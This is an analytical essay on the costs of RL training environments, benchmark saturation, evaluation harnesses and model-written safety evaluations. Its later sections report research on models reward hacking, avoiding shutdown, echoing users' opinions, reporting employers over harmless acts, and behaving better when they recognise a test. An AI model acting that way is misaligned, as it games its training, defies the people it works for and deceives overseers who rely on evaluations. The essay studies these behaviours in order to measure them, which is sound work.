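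Eight attempts by a model are enough to identify many tasks that are too easy, but not to tell a hard task from an impossible one. A model that solves a task 2 per cent of the time will fail all eight attempts 85 per cent of the time. A quick trial also won't expose a task that is open to reward hacking, because the hacked attempts score well. Paying more for tasks is therefore most justified when the extra money removes faults that don't show up in the scores.

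Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agrees with the direction of Mechanize's argument but thinks it overstates average spending per environment by perhaps a factor of ten or more. Customer token prices include a markup, which could easily be threefold. Laboratories also train on many smaller tasks, and most don't need such long attempts. His rough estimate for a hard software engineering task is 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to $1 each, or $10 to $1,000 in total. The $440 threshold falls within that range, so on his figures a laboratory might sensibly buy expensive tasks for its hardest training and cheap ones for the rest.

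Greenblatt also expects laboratories to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on the compute used to train on them. Laboratories already have an industrial process for buying more compute, but they can't quickly find good ways to spend ten times as much on building environments. This is a reason to expect low spending even if good tasks are valuable. If anything, a shortage of good tasks makes each one more valuable.

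### What laboratories have paid since

Mechanize's forecast came due in August 2026. Laboratories and their suppliers keep most prices private, so the best evidence on typical prices is still the interviews that Barber and Denain published in January. Several interviewees agreed on a range of $200 to $2,000 per task. One founder said that $20,000 was possible but rare, and such prices came up for especially complex software engineering. In January, about five months after the forecast was made, a few thousand dollars was therefore still above the usual range.

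Mechanize's recruitment material suggests that its tasks cost more than that to make. According to Mechanize, one engineer owns each task from the first idea to the finished grader, and a typical task takes about a week. Its *Software Engineer* (2026), a job advertisement from February, offered $350,000 a year, and its *Senior Software Engineer* offered a base salary of $400,000. At one task a week, wages come to between $6,700 and $7,700 per task, before bonuses, computing and other people's reviews.

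The price a laboratory pays depends on how many customers share this cost. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones. If four laboratories shared a wage bill of $6,700, each would pay less than $1,700, which is within the range from the interviews. However, *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that most of the specialised companies it names sell under exclusive contracts. Under such a contract, a single buyer would have to cover the whole cost unless investors absorbed part of it. Mechanize raised $9.1 million in April 2026 at a valuation of $500 million, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*.

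The forecast therefore seems roughly right about the expensive end of the market, but nobody outside the laboratories can check the average. Greenblatt's correction would lower Mechanize's figure from $2,400 to about $240, near the bottom of the interview range. But that range covers only the tasks laboratories buy, not the many they extract automatically from existing code, which would lower the average.

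Total spending has grown. Mercor, a company that hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to train and test models, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than a year earlier. About 91 per cent came from companies that develop large AI models. These figures come from a financial document reported on by The Information and summarised in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026). In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, which makes training environments (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Some researchers think such environments could replace human feedback in certain uses, so Mercor may have bought Deeptune partly to protect itself against a fall in demand for its experts.

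But spending on computation has probably grown faster. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is quadrupling each year. Mercor expected its annualised revenue to rise from $2 billion in June to $2.8 billion by December, a pace that would double it in a year. One supplier's revenue is weak evidence about the whole market, and one founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories were doing substantially more of this work themselves. Still, the comparison suggests that laboratories are buying more hand-built work even as it becomes a smaller share of their costs.

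Spending on environments was already small compared with spending on compute. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026. The first figure is about 5 per cent of the second. Barber and Denain expect compute spending to far exceed environment spending even after allowing for the difference in size between the two companies.

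Daniel Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimates instead that human data costs more than compute. He counts only the additional compute for post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text, while the $19 billion covers all of OpenAI's research and development. He also counts all human data, not just environments. *Feeding the machine* relays rough estimates that AI companies were spending over $10 billion a year on all such data, but warns that there are no good statistics. Because the two comparisons cover different spending, Kang and the Epoch interviewers may both be right. His is more useful for judging whether handwork limits post-training, and theirs for judging how much of a laboratory's budget it takes.

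Better tasks can be valuable without making progress faster than it has been. Greenblatt argued that laboratories had been improving their environments all along, and that this had probably driven a substantial part of the progress since late 2024. The existing trend therefore already includes such improvements. He was replying to people who in 2025 expected a sudden jump in ability once laboratories replaced their crude early environments with good ones. He compares better environments to the many other advances that each feel dramatic to the people working on them but together produce a fairly steady trend, which would have slowed without them. On this view, a laboratory has to keep improving its tasks to avoid falling behind, but should not expect to leap ahead by doing so.

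### Why difficulty needs tuning

A model learns nothing from even a well-made task if every attempt gets the same score. A model that solves a task 2 per cent of the time will usually succeed at least once in 64 attempts, but one that solves it 0.1 per cent of the time has only about a 6 per cent chance of doing so. A developer can run more attempts, but would need nearly 700 for an even chance of seeing a success, which would cost about $5,200 at Mechanize's price of $7.50 per attempt. More compute can therefore partly substitute for careful tuning, but it is expensive.

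More attempts cannot help a model solve an impossible task. A laboratory can check whether a task is possible by asking a second person to solve it without seeing the answer. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees would accept a success rate of zero only after somebody had done this. Some interviewees want a few tasks that the model cannot solve yet. One suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0, 5 and 30 per cent, because training on the easier ones may help the model learn to solve the harder ones. Once the model solves a task about 70 per cent of the time, the developer might replace it with a harder one.

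Even a useful attempt in reinforcement learning gives a model very little information. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord compares reinforcement learning with a model's initial training, in which it learns to predict the next token of a text. Each token can carry up to 16 bits at first, and he estimates that it carries about 3 bits by the end, when the model can predict most of the text. In reinforcement learning, a pass or fail after a whole attempt carries at most one bit. If an attempt takes a million tokens, the model gets around a millionth as much information as in initial training for the same computation.

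The figure of one bit applies only when passes and fails are equally likely. An expected result is less informative, as the standard formula for information shows, where p is the success rate:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Success rate | Most information per attempt | Most information from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 64 bits |
| 30% or 70% | 0.88 bits | 56 bits |
| 5% | 0.29 bits | 18 bits |
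| 2% | 0.14 bits | 9 bits |

At Mechanize's price of $480 for 64 attempts, information costs at least $7.50 a bit when the model succeeds half the time, and about $53 a bit when it succeeds 2 per cent of the time. A 2 per cent success rate is therefore closer to the workable minimum for a laboratory than to the ideal. The table also implies that tasks with a 70 per cent success rate are still informative, so developers who drop them must have another reason, such as the limited room for improvement.

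Ord notes that his figures are upper limits and that a model may not absorb all the information available in either kind of training. The information also differs in value, since knowing whether an attempt worked is nearly always relevant, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment rarely matters. A grader can convey more than one bit by giving partial credit, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from even a very precise score.

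Designers can make each attempt more informative by giving partial credit. Mechanize's engineers combine conventional tests with a rubric for a model grader, so a solution that works but ignores the conventions of the surrounding code can score lower than one that follows them. This extra information becomes more valuable as attempts get longer and more expensive. But partial credit also gives a model more criteria to exploit, so the designer has to check that each one rewards something people want.

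When old tasks are too easy for a new model, a developer has to make them harder but can often keep the software. Kourabi and Patel report that laboratories buy imitation websites once and reuse them for later models, so a developer can set harder tasks on the same imitation shopping site.

### Tasks that machines make

When a developer spends more on compute for each task, the task's price matters less, so machine-made tasks have to be useful as well as cheap. Suppose, in the earlier model, that machine-made tasks cost nothing, while hand-built ones cost $1,000 and are useful 80 per cent of the time. If the developer spends $2,400 on compute for each task, at least 56 per cent of the machine-made tasks have to be useful to match the hand-built ones. At $24,000, 77 per cent have to be. More compute therefore makes cheap, poor tasks less attractive, whether people or machines make them. But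 if machine-made tasks were as good as hand-built ones, the hand-built ones would have no advantage at any level of compute.

Programming comes closest to this. Kourabi and Patel describe how the automated system SWE-rebench turns public code into tasks:

1. It starts with about 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, from 30,000 repositories. It keeps those that programmers merged into the main code, that have an adequate description of the problem, and that add or change tests.
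2. A language model reads the files in the repository and writes instructions for installing the software.
3. The system runs the tests before and after the programmers' own fix. It accepts the task only if at least one test fails beforehand, all the failing tests pass afterwards, and no test that passed before now fails.

This leaves 21,336 tasks, or just under 5 per cent of the original changes. Another system, SWE-smith, starts from working code and breaks it. It may ask a language model to introduce a subtle error, or it may remove a loop by a fixed rule, undo an old fix, or combine several bugs into a harder task. It keeps a bug only if the bug makes at least one existing test fail.

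DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. At Mechanize's pace of one task per engineer per week, one engineer would need about 470 years to make that many by hand. This is strong evidence against Mechanize's prediction that laboratories would generally turn away from automatic methods. The V3.2 tasks date from around the time of the forecast, but Kourabi and Patel still expected the leading laboratories to use similar systems in 2026.

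These systems depend heavily on work that programmers did for other reasons. The programmers found the bugs, fixed them and wrote the tests, and the systems repackage the results. Good code with a long history has therefore become valuable. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that suppliers spend huge amounts on companies' private repositories, and Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers are acquiring defunct startups just to get their repositories. In this case, automation has reduced the need for people to write tasks but raised the price of work they have already done.

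The automatic checks also miss some faults. Mechanize describes a grader that required a specific parameter name the model could not have known. Running the tests before and after the fix, as SWE-rebench does, would not catch this, because the programmer's own fix would use the expected name. In another of Mechanize's examples, a prompt told the model to push its work to the main branch. The model made its own copy of the repository and pushed to the main branch there, but the grader checked the original and gave it zero. Somebody has to read such an attempt to see that the failure reflects the prompt more than the model's ability.

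Mechanize's engineers spend more time on this quality control than on any other part of a task. They write little code themselves and mostly direct coding agents, which also write tests and analyse other agents' attempts. The company expects to automate more of the process but also expects tasks to become complex enough to need teams of engineers. Barber and Denain heard a similar account from other suppliers. One founder said that finding experts was not that hard, but managing them and checking their work was. A researcher worried that contractors might just be using language models to do the writing they were hired for.

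Automation has worked less well for copies of whole applications. A laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that suppliers often have a model quickly write a website that is too buggy to be useful. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, and a better copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. Kourabi and Patel reported that people still wrote most rubrics for specialised work in early 2026, but they saw considerable promise in having models draft rubrics from reliable sources.

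Better models should make environments easier to build, which gives suppliers a reason to sell quickly. ChinaTalk describes suppliers selling the same product to as many customers as they can before it loses its value. A laboratory that waits long enough may as well ask GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current leading model, to build an environment for making slides. A hand-built environment for a common office task may therefore be worth a lot for only a short time.

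Greenblatt expects this change to be gradual, because models will help people build mediocre environments before they can build good ones on their own. In 2025 he guessed that engineers needed a few days to build a high-quality new class of environment. He thought a model might therefore need to complete 24-hour tasks with at least 80 per cent reliability to build one mostly alone, and he expected this in about three years. By METR's usual count, GPT-5.6 Sol was still well short of that level in June 2026. But METR's other counts gave much longer times, and Greenblatt was unsure of his requirement, so this comparison is only rough.

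### If models learn on the job

A model that could learn a new job as an employee does might not need special training for it. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel noted that laboratories were paying for environments that taught models to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel. He argued that if models will soon learn such skills on the job, building them in beforehand is pointless. If they won't, he argued, human-like AI is not close, because people don't need to rehearse every program they might someday use. Mechanize says Patel is one of its investors, and his argument implies that the company will lose its market if models soon learn on the job.

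One reply is that this training is a way to build an automated AI researcher, which could then work out how to make machines learn as people do. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that has occupied human researchers for so long. He also points out that an AI researcher would not need a consultant's skill with slides, yet laboratories train models to make them. He infers that they don't expect models to pick up such skills on their own. But laboratories might buy slide-making tasks to sell a better product this year, whatever they expect models to learn on their own in five years.

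Another reply is that teaching a common skill once during training is more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it again. Patel accepts this for tools such as browsers, but he thinks it overlooks how much of a job is specific to one workplace. He describes a biologist whose recent work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that this was an ordinary image-classification problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel answers that her laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and that nobody would find it worthwhile to build a new training pipeline for each such small task.

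This objection limits what hand-built tasks can do but does not make them useless. A laboratory can teach a model to read microscope images in general and let it learn the details of one biologist's slides later. The dilemma also applies only if learning on the job arrives soon. Patel himself expected human-level ability of this kind to take another 5 to 10 years, which leaves a supplier plenty of time to sell tasks that laboratories need.

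In a later essay, Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel asks why models have improved more slowly at using computers than at programming. Results are often easy to check in both. For example, a program can confirm whether an order went through. He thinks the neglected difference is that a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a code repository to practise the same task on, whereas Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising the same purchase on its real website. A training task therefore has to be checkable and also "grindable," his word for repeatable at scale.

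An imitation online shop lets a model attempt the same task many times, and part of its price pays for that. Patel expects models to get much better at using computers once they can write accurate imitations themselves. However, he sees no such solution for winning an election, building a business or arguing a court case. The result may take months or years to arrive, and nobody can rerun the same campaign a thousand times with small changes to find out what worked. More compute does not speed up an election, and building a simulated one by hand would require predicting how voters and rivals would respond, which is most of what the model is supposed to learn.

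For such skills, Patel thinks models will have to learn more from each real experience, an aim close to Silver and Sutton's. In one method he describes, a model works through a long session on a project, with the whole history available. Training then adjusts the original model to make the same predictions without that history, so what it learned in the session becomes permanent. The method needs no grader for each task and provides a signal for every token instead of one score at the end. In Patel's picture of late 2027, the user would still give a thumbs up or down after a week of work, so a little human judgement would decide which sessions the model learns from.

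He also suggests, more speculatively, that a model could build its own simulation of a workplace and practise there. EfficientZero, which plays Atari games, does something similar on a small scale by playing dozens of imagined games for each step in the real one. Patel thinks EfficientZero would probably beat a human beginner after both had played a new game for two hours. If language models could do this for ordinary jobs, they would use compute to generate their own practice tasks, and suppliers of environments would lose much of their business. But a model would learn the wrong lessons from an inaccurate simulation, and a workplace is much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

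This later essay gives hand-built tasks a larger role than the original dilemma did. Patel now thinks that training on checkable tasks produces an agent that can find its way around an unfamiliar problem and try another approach when it gets stuck. Such an agent is competent enough to start real work and learn from it. On this view, the tasks are useful even if models later learn most of their skills on the job.

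One reader had made much the same point in a comment on the December essay on Dwarkesh Podcast, suggesting that practice in enough different environments might teach a model how to learn. The reader proposed testing whether models trained on more environments pick up new tasks faster in use, without further training. If they do, and the effect grows with the number of environments, then the supposedly pointless preparation leads to learning on the job.

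The evidence on how well reinforcement learning generalises is mixed so far. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Chetan Rane, who runs the environments business at Scale AI, a supplier of training data, said that some generalisation happens but "there are fundamental limitations." Ord suspects that reinforcement learning produces great depth in the skills a laboratory chooses and less breadth outside them. When DeepMind trained a system on one Atari game, the system usually found it harder to learn another. This may not be true of language models, which start with much broader knowledge.

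Which tasks are worth paying for depends on how well skills transfer between tasks. If they transfer poorly, a laboratory needs a good imitation of each program its customers use, and more compute increases the loss from getting one wrong. If they transfer well, an Excel task is valuable mainly for the variety it adds, and a laboratory that already has thousands of environments might gain more from an unusual task than from a perfect copy of another office program.

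## How quickly benchmarks saturate and whether models can write new ones

Evaluation tasks, like training tasks, become less useful as models improve. Once the best models solve nearly all of a benchmark, it no longer shows which of them is better, and somebody has to build another. In the opinion essay *Why Evals are Hard*, Pesce (2026) argues that each new benchmark lasts a shorter time than the one before. His example is MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that went from breakthrough to useless in roughly two years. If experts spend months building a test that models then beat within months, people will struggle to keep up by hand, which raises the question of whether models should write the tests too.

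### Two benchmarks that lasted months

Two recent benchmarks fit Pesce's account well. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of about 50 research-level mathematics problems published by Epoch AI. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal.

| Benchmark | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, original set | July 2025 | Best at launch | about 5% |
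| | October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| | March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected set | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard test software | March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, with OpenAI's own memory features | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |

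Tier 4 lasted 14 months. After scoring 97.6 per cent, GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). ARC Prize previewed its games in the summer of 2025 and released the benchmark in March 2026. A model scored 99.9 per cent about five months later, which is less time than the last stage of preparation alone had taken.

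The jump from 38 to 97.6 per cent overstates six months of progress by an unknown amount, because Epoch AI replaced the faulty problems between the two results. The corrected set still separated the leading models in September. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 87.8 per cent and its Opus 5 scored 73.2, according to OpenAI's results as reproduced by the software company Vellum.

Pesce thinks benchmarks fail early mainly because their questions end up in the training data. Epoch AI could check this for Tier 4 because OpenAI, which had paid for the benchmark, held 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, while Epoch AI kept the other 20 private. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI held and 55 per cent of the private ones. If the model had memorised solutions, it would have done better on the problems OpenAI held.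 GPT-5.4 Pro is an earlier model than GPT-6 Astra, but with an overall score of 38 per cent, the benchmark was already well on its way to saturation.

A company can also train for a benchmark without seeing its questions. Opus 5, the first Anthropic model developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, scored nearly four times the previous record on that benchmark. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 improved much less on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning says this fits training on similar puzzles, though his test cannot identify what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributes the ARC-AGI-3 gain to better reasoning. Both could be true, and in either case a high score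 on a famous benchmark is weaker evidence of ability on unfamiliar tasks than it was when the benchmark came out.

The scoring rule can cause saturation too. ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the number a good human player takes:

level score = min(1, (human actions / model actions)²)

A model that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 0.25, and one that needs ten times as many gets 0.01. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. Ordinary players therefore score well below 100 per cent, although people have solved every game. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games. With its own memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96 per cent of levels, and about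 half as many on average. The rule gives no credit for beating the human figure, so a future model could halve Astra's number of actions without scoring higher.

### What a harness changes

The two September scores for Astra come from the same model and the same games, but differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The harness sends the model a description of each screen and carries out the action the model chooses. It also determines how much of the game's history the model receives, which matters a great deal in a game that takes hundreds of moves to learn.

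OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness hampered GPT-5.6 Sol by discarding its private reasoning after each move. On the next move, the model could read its past actions and some brief notes but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters.

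OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning from one move to the next and replaced deletion with "compaction," in which the model summarises old material when space runs out. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results under two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness adds features the developer designed for its model, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction.

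| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning on each move mostly improved Astra's score under the Standard harness, but even with maximum reasoning it scored 34 points lower than it did with memory and no reasoning. A model with memory doesn't have to work out its earlier conclusions again, and the 99.9 per cent run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7 per cent run.

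The 62.7 per cent figure is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including its own, set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7 against 7.8. The higher figure is more useful for judging what Astra can do for customers, since they get the memory features. At the end of October, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) still gave both scores as the model's results.

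A harness can also contain the answer. When researchers working with Duke University gave Opus 4.6 a harness hand-made for one of the games, the model scored 97.1 per cent on that game and 0 on an unfamiliar one. This fits Sutton's pattern, because the built-in knowledge helped only on the game it was made for, whereas a general memory feature helped across the whole set. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, makes a similar distinction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rejects harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided that the developer reports them along with the cost.

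Harnesses, the software around a model, also make it hard to say when a benchmark saturated. Strands Agents, a maker of agent software, claims to have scored 99.95 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 using Opus 5 with its own harness, compared with the model's official score of 30.16 per cent. No one has independently confirmed this. If the claim is right, a model from July could already solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-3, and the change by September was partly in the harnesses.

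### Tasks too long to time

METR's time horizon should be harder to saturate, because tasks can always get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. Each model attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50 per cent.

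METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than h to estimate it. If, for example, b = 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete 67 per cent of 8-hour tasks, and a model with twice the horizon would complete 80 per cent. With 26 such tasks, luck typically moves the result by about 9 percentage points, so the tasks can barely distinguish the two models. Longer tasks would help, but only 5 of the 228 in METR's suite took 16 hours or more. In May 2026, METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

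Adding long tasks makes the estimates more precise. In January, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, including an increase from 14 to 31 in tasks of 8 hours or longer. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The choice of tasks also changed the trend. Since 2024, the time horizon had doubled every 109 days on the old suite and every 89 days on the new one.

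However, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks, down from 6 of the 14 before, and relied on estimates for the rest. Timing is expensive because it takes skilled people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR contracts software engineers, machine learning researchers and security specialists with about five years' experience on average, and takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. Suppose each person earns $100 an hour and METR wants three successes per task. If everyone succeeds, a half-hour task costs $150 and a 40-hour task costs $12,000. The 40-hour task costs $24,000 if half of the people fail after a week's work. ARC Prize, by contrast, could test members of the public, who tried about nine games in a 90-minute session for $115, or roughly $13 a game.

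Leaving out the people who give up also makes a long task look shorter than it is if they would have been the slowest, and more people presumably give up on a week-long task than on an hour-long one.

Even if the human times were accurate, doubling the time would not always make a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming a constant increase. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, extra human time added almost nothing to the difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling of the time horizon can therefore be a large or small advance, depending on the task lengths involved.

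Pesce argues that if it takes several weeks to judge whether a model can manage a project for several weeks, the only real test is to give it the job, and evaluation becomes the same thing as use. That overstates the difficulty for most tasks, since models usually finish much faster than people do. METR says its thousand or so runs should take about a day, but in practice an evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, partly because software breaks or tasks need repair, and partly because several people have to check the attempts that look like reward hacking. Faster computers would shorten the runs but do little to speed up the repairs and checking.

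The full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure." METR has responded by building a new suite of tasks. The suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

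### What takes a saturated benchmark's place

When a benchmark saturates, its questions no longer help compare the best models. Building benchmarks by hand becomes obsolete only if nobody needs a replacement or if machines can build one. Faster saturation by itself means more handwork for a laboratory or regulator that still wants to know what the newest model can do. A $1 million benchmark costs about $42,000 per month of use if it lasts two years, and about $167,000 per month if it lasts six months.

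Epoch AI's next mathematics benchmark shows how people can reduce that work. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes 68 conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof, so nobody needs to know the answers beforehand. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose the 68 from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3 per cent and the other four models solved none.

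Mathematicians had produced most of the raw material for their own reasons, as programmers had for the automatically extracted coding tasks. A person still decided which questions were worth asking. So far, the benchmark doesn't distinguish four of the five models from one another.

Adamczewski and Bloom argue that such a benchmark is useful even though AI companies already announce solutions to open problems. They cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who observed that companies announce successes but not failures. Solving ten problems is a much stronger result if a model tried 12 than if it tried 1,000. The announcements also tend to leave out what the attempts cost and how much mathematicians helped. The benchmark removes these uncertainties by using a fixed list of problems, a fixed budget and no human guidance, and having a better model does not provide any of these conditions.

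### Evaluations that models write and run

Models have had more success at writing evaluations of what a system tends to do than of what it can do. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) had language models write 154 sets of questions on topics such as political views and the wish to avoid being shut down. Another model filtered out poor questions. Human raters found the questions relevant and agreed with 90 to 100 per cent of the labels marking which answer showed the behaviour. The tests also led to the new finding that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinion back to them.

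Most of these tests were multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks the answer accepting shutdown might still resist when it has the means. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one model tests another through long conversations with simulated users and tools. People write short instructions about what to investigate, and Anthropic's first study used 111 of them on 14 models. In one set of scenarios, the tested model worked at an organisation and found apparent wrongdoing. Some models tried to report their employers even when the act was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggested that they were reacting to the pattern of the story more than to actual harm.

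Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025 and which has no connection with the mathematician, measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. To find out whether a model encourages users' delusions, for example, it works as follows:

1. A researcher describes the behaviour and may add example conversations. A model studies the description and sets out what would count as an instance.
2. A model drafts scenarios, each with a user, a setting and a reason why the behaviour might appear. One might involve a man who believes that his neighbours are sending him coded messages.
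3. Another model plays the man and anything else in the scenario, while the model under test responds as it would to a customer.
4. A judge model reads each conversation and scores the behaviour from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

The researcher can change the description and rerun the process, so an evaluation takes days to make instead of the months a hand-built one might take. The scenarios can also be new each time, which makes them much harder to memorise than a fixed benchmark.

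Anthropic tested the judges on 40 conversations that people had scored by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 would mean an identical ordering, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's had a correlation of 0.75. With only 40 conversations, the true figure for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.93. Anthropic also instructed models to show ten different quirks and checked whether Bloom could tell them from ordinary models. It succeeded for nine quirks, and for the tenth, the ordinary model turned out to have the quirk too.

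This is good evidence that models can recognise a behaviour someone has described to them. It is weaker evidence that the scenarios are good, because a judge can score every conversation correctly even if the conversations miss the situations where the behaviour matters.

### How far generated tests can replace curated ones

A model asked for a thousand scenarios tends to write many variations on a few ideas. If the results of any two scenarios have an average correlation of ρ, then n scenarios carry about as much information as

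n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a modest correlation of 0.05, 100 scenarios are worth about 17 independent ones, and 1,000 are worth just under 20. The other 900 scenarios cost nine times as much compute as the first 100 and add almost nothing. People repeat themselves too. METR (2026) sorts its tasks into about 80 families of similar ones. But a developer who wants more variety from a model usually has to supply it, with different instructions or examples, and Petri's 111 starting points did this job.

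Related models may also share blind spots. If the model that drafts the scenarios, the one that plays them out and the judge all learned from similar data, they may all regard the same fault as normal. Using models from several companies reduces this risk, though companies train on much of the same text. A fault can also escape simply because nobody described it. OpenAI could have run a tool like Bloom on every version of ChatGPT without finding the goblins, since no researcher would have thought to ask for them. (Judges that are less capable than the model they assess have a further problem, which more scenarios do not solve.)

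A model may detect that it is being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for signs of this in models' written reasoning. Over one experimental OpenAI training run, the rate at which the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. When the researchers altered the reasoning, models took fewer covert actions if it indicated that they were in a test and more if it did not.

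A model that recognises tests can score as safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and in 2 per cent of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 2 per cent of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 9.8 per cent. At 20.6 per cent recognition the measured rate is 8.4 per cent, and at 90 per cent it is 2.8 per cent, although the model's behaviour towards customers hasn't changed. The true recognition rate could be higher than 20.6 per cent, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

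Generated scenarios are particularly easy for models to recognize as tests, since an invented company with evidence of a scandal in its inbox does not look much like ordinary work. Petri 2.0, which Anthropic released in January 2026, tries to correct this by having another model check whether each step of a scenario looks realistic, so that the tester can revise it. However much compute developers put into this check, it depends on what the checking model rates as realistic, and a stronger model under test may detect clues that the check fails to flag. Scenarios based on real customers' conversations would be more convincing, where privacy allows their use.

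METR's November update describes a more direct test of whether models can do the whole job. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers scored the results. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. They were judging by the needs of one organisation that studies the most capable systems, so a less demanding user might have found some of them useful. The result is compatible with Bloom's success, because a researcher who uses Bloom has already decided which behaviour is worth measuring, whereas METR left that decision to the models.

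## What experts contribute to an evaluation

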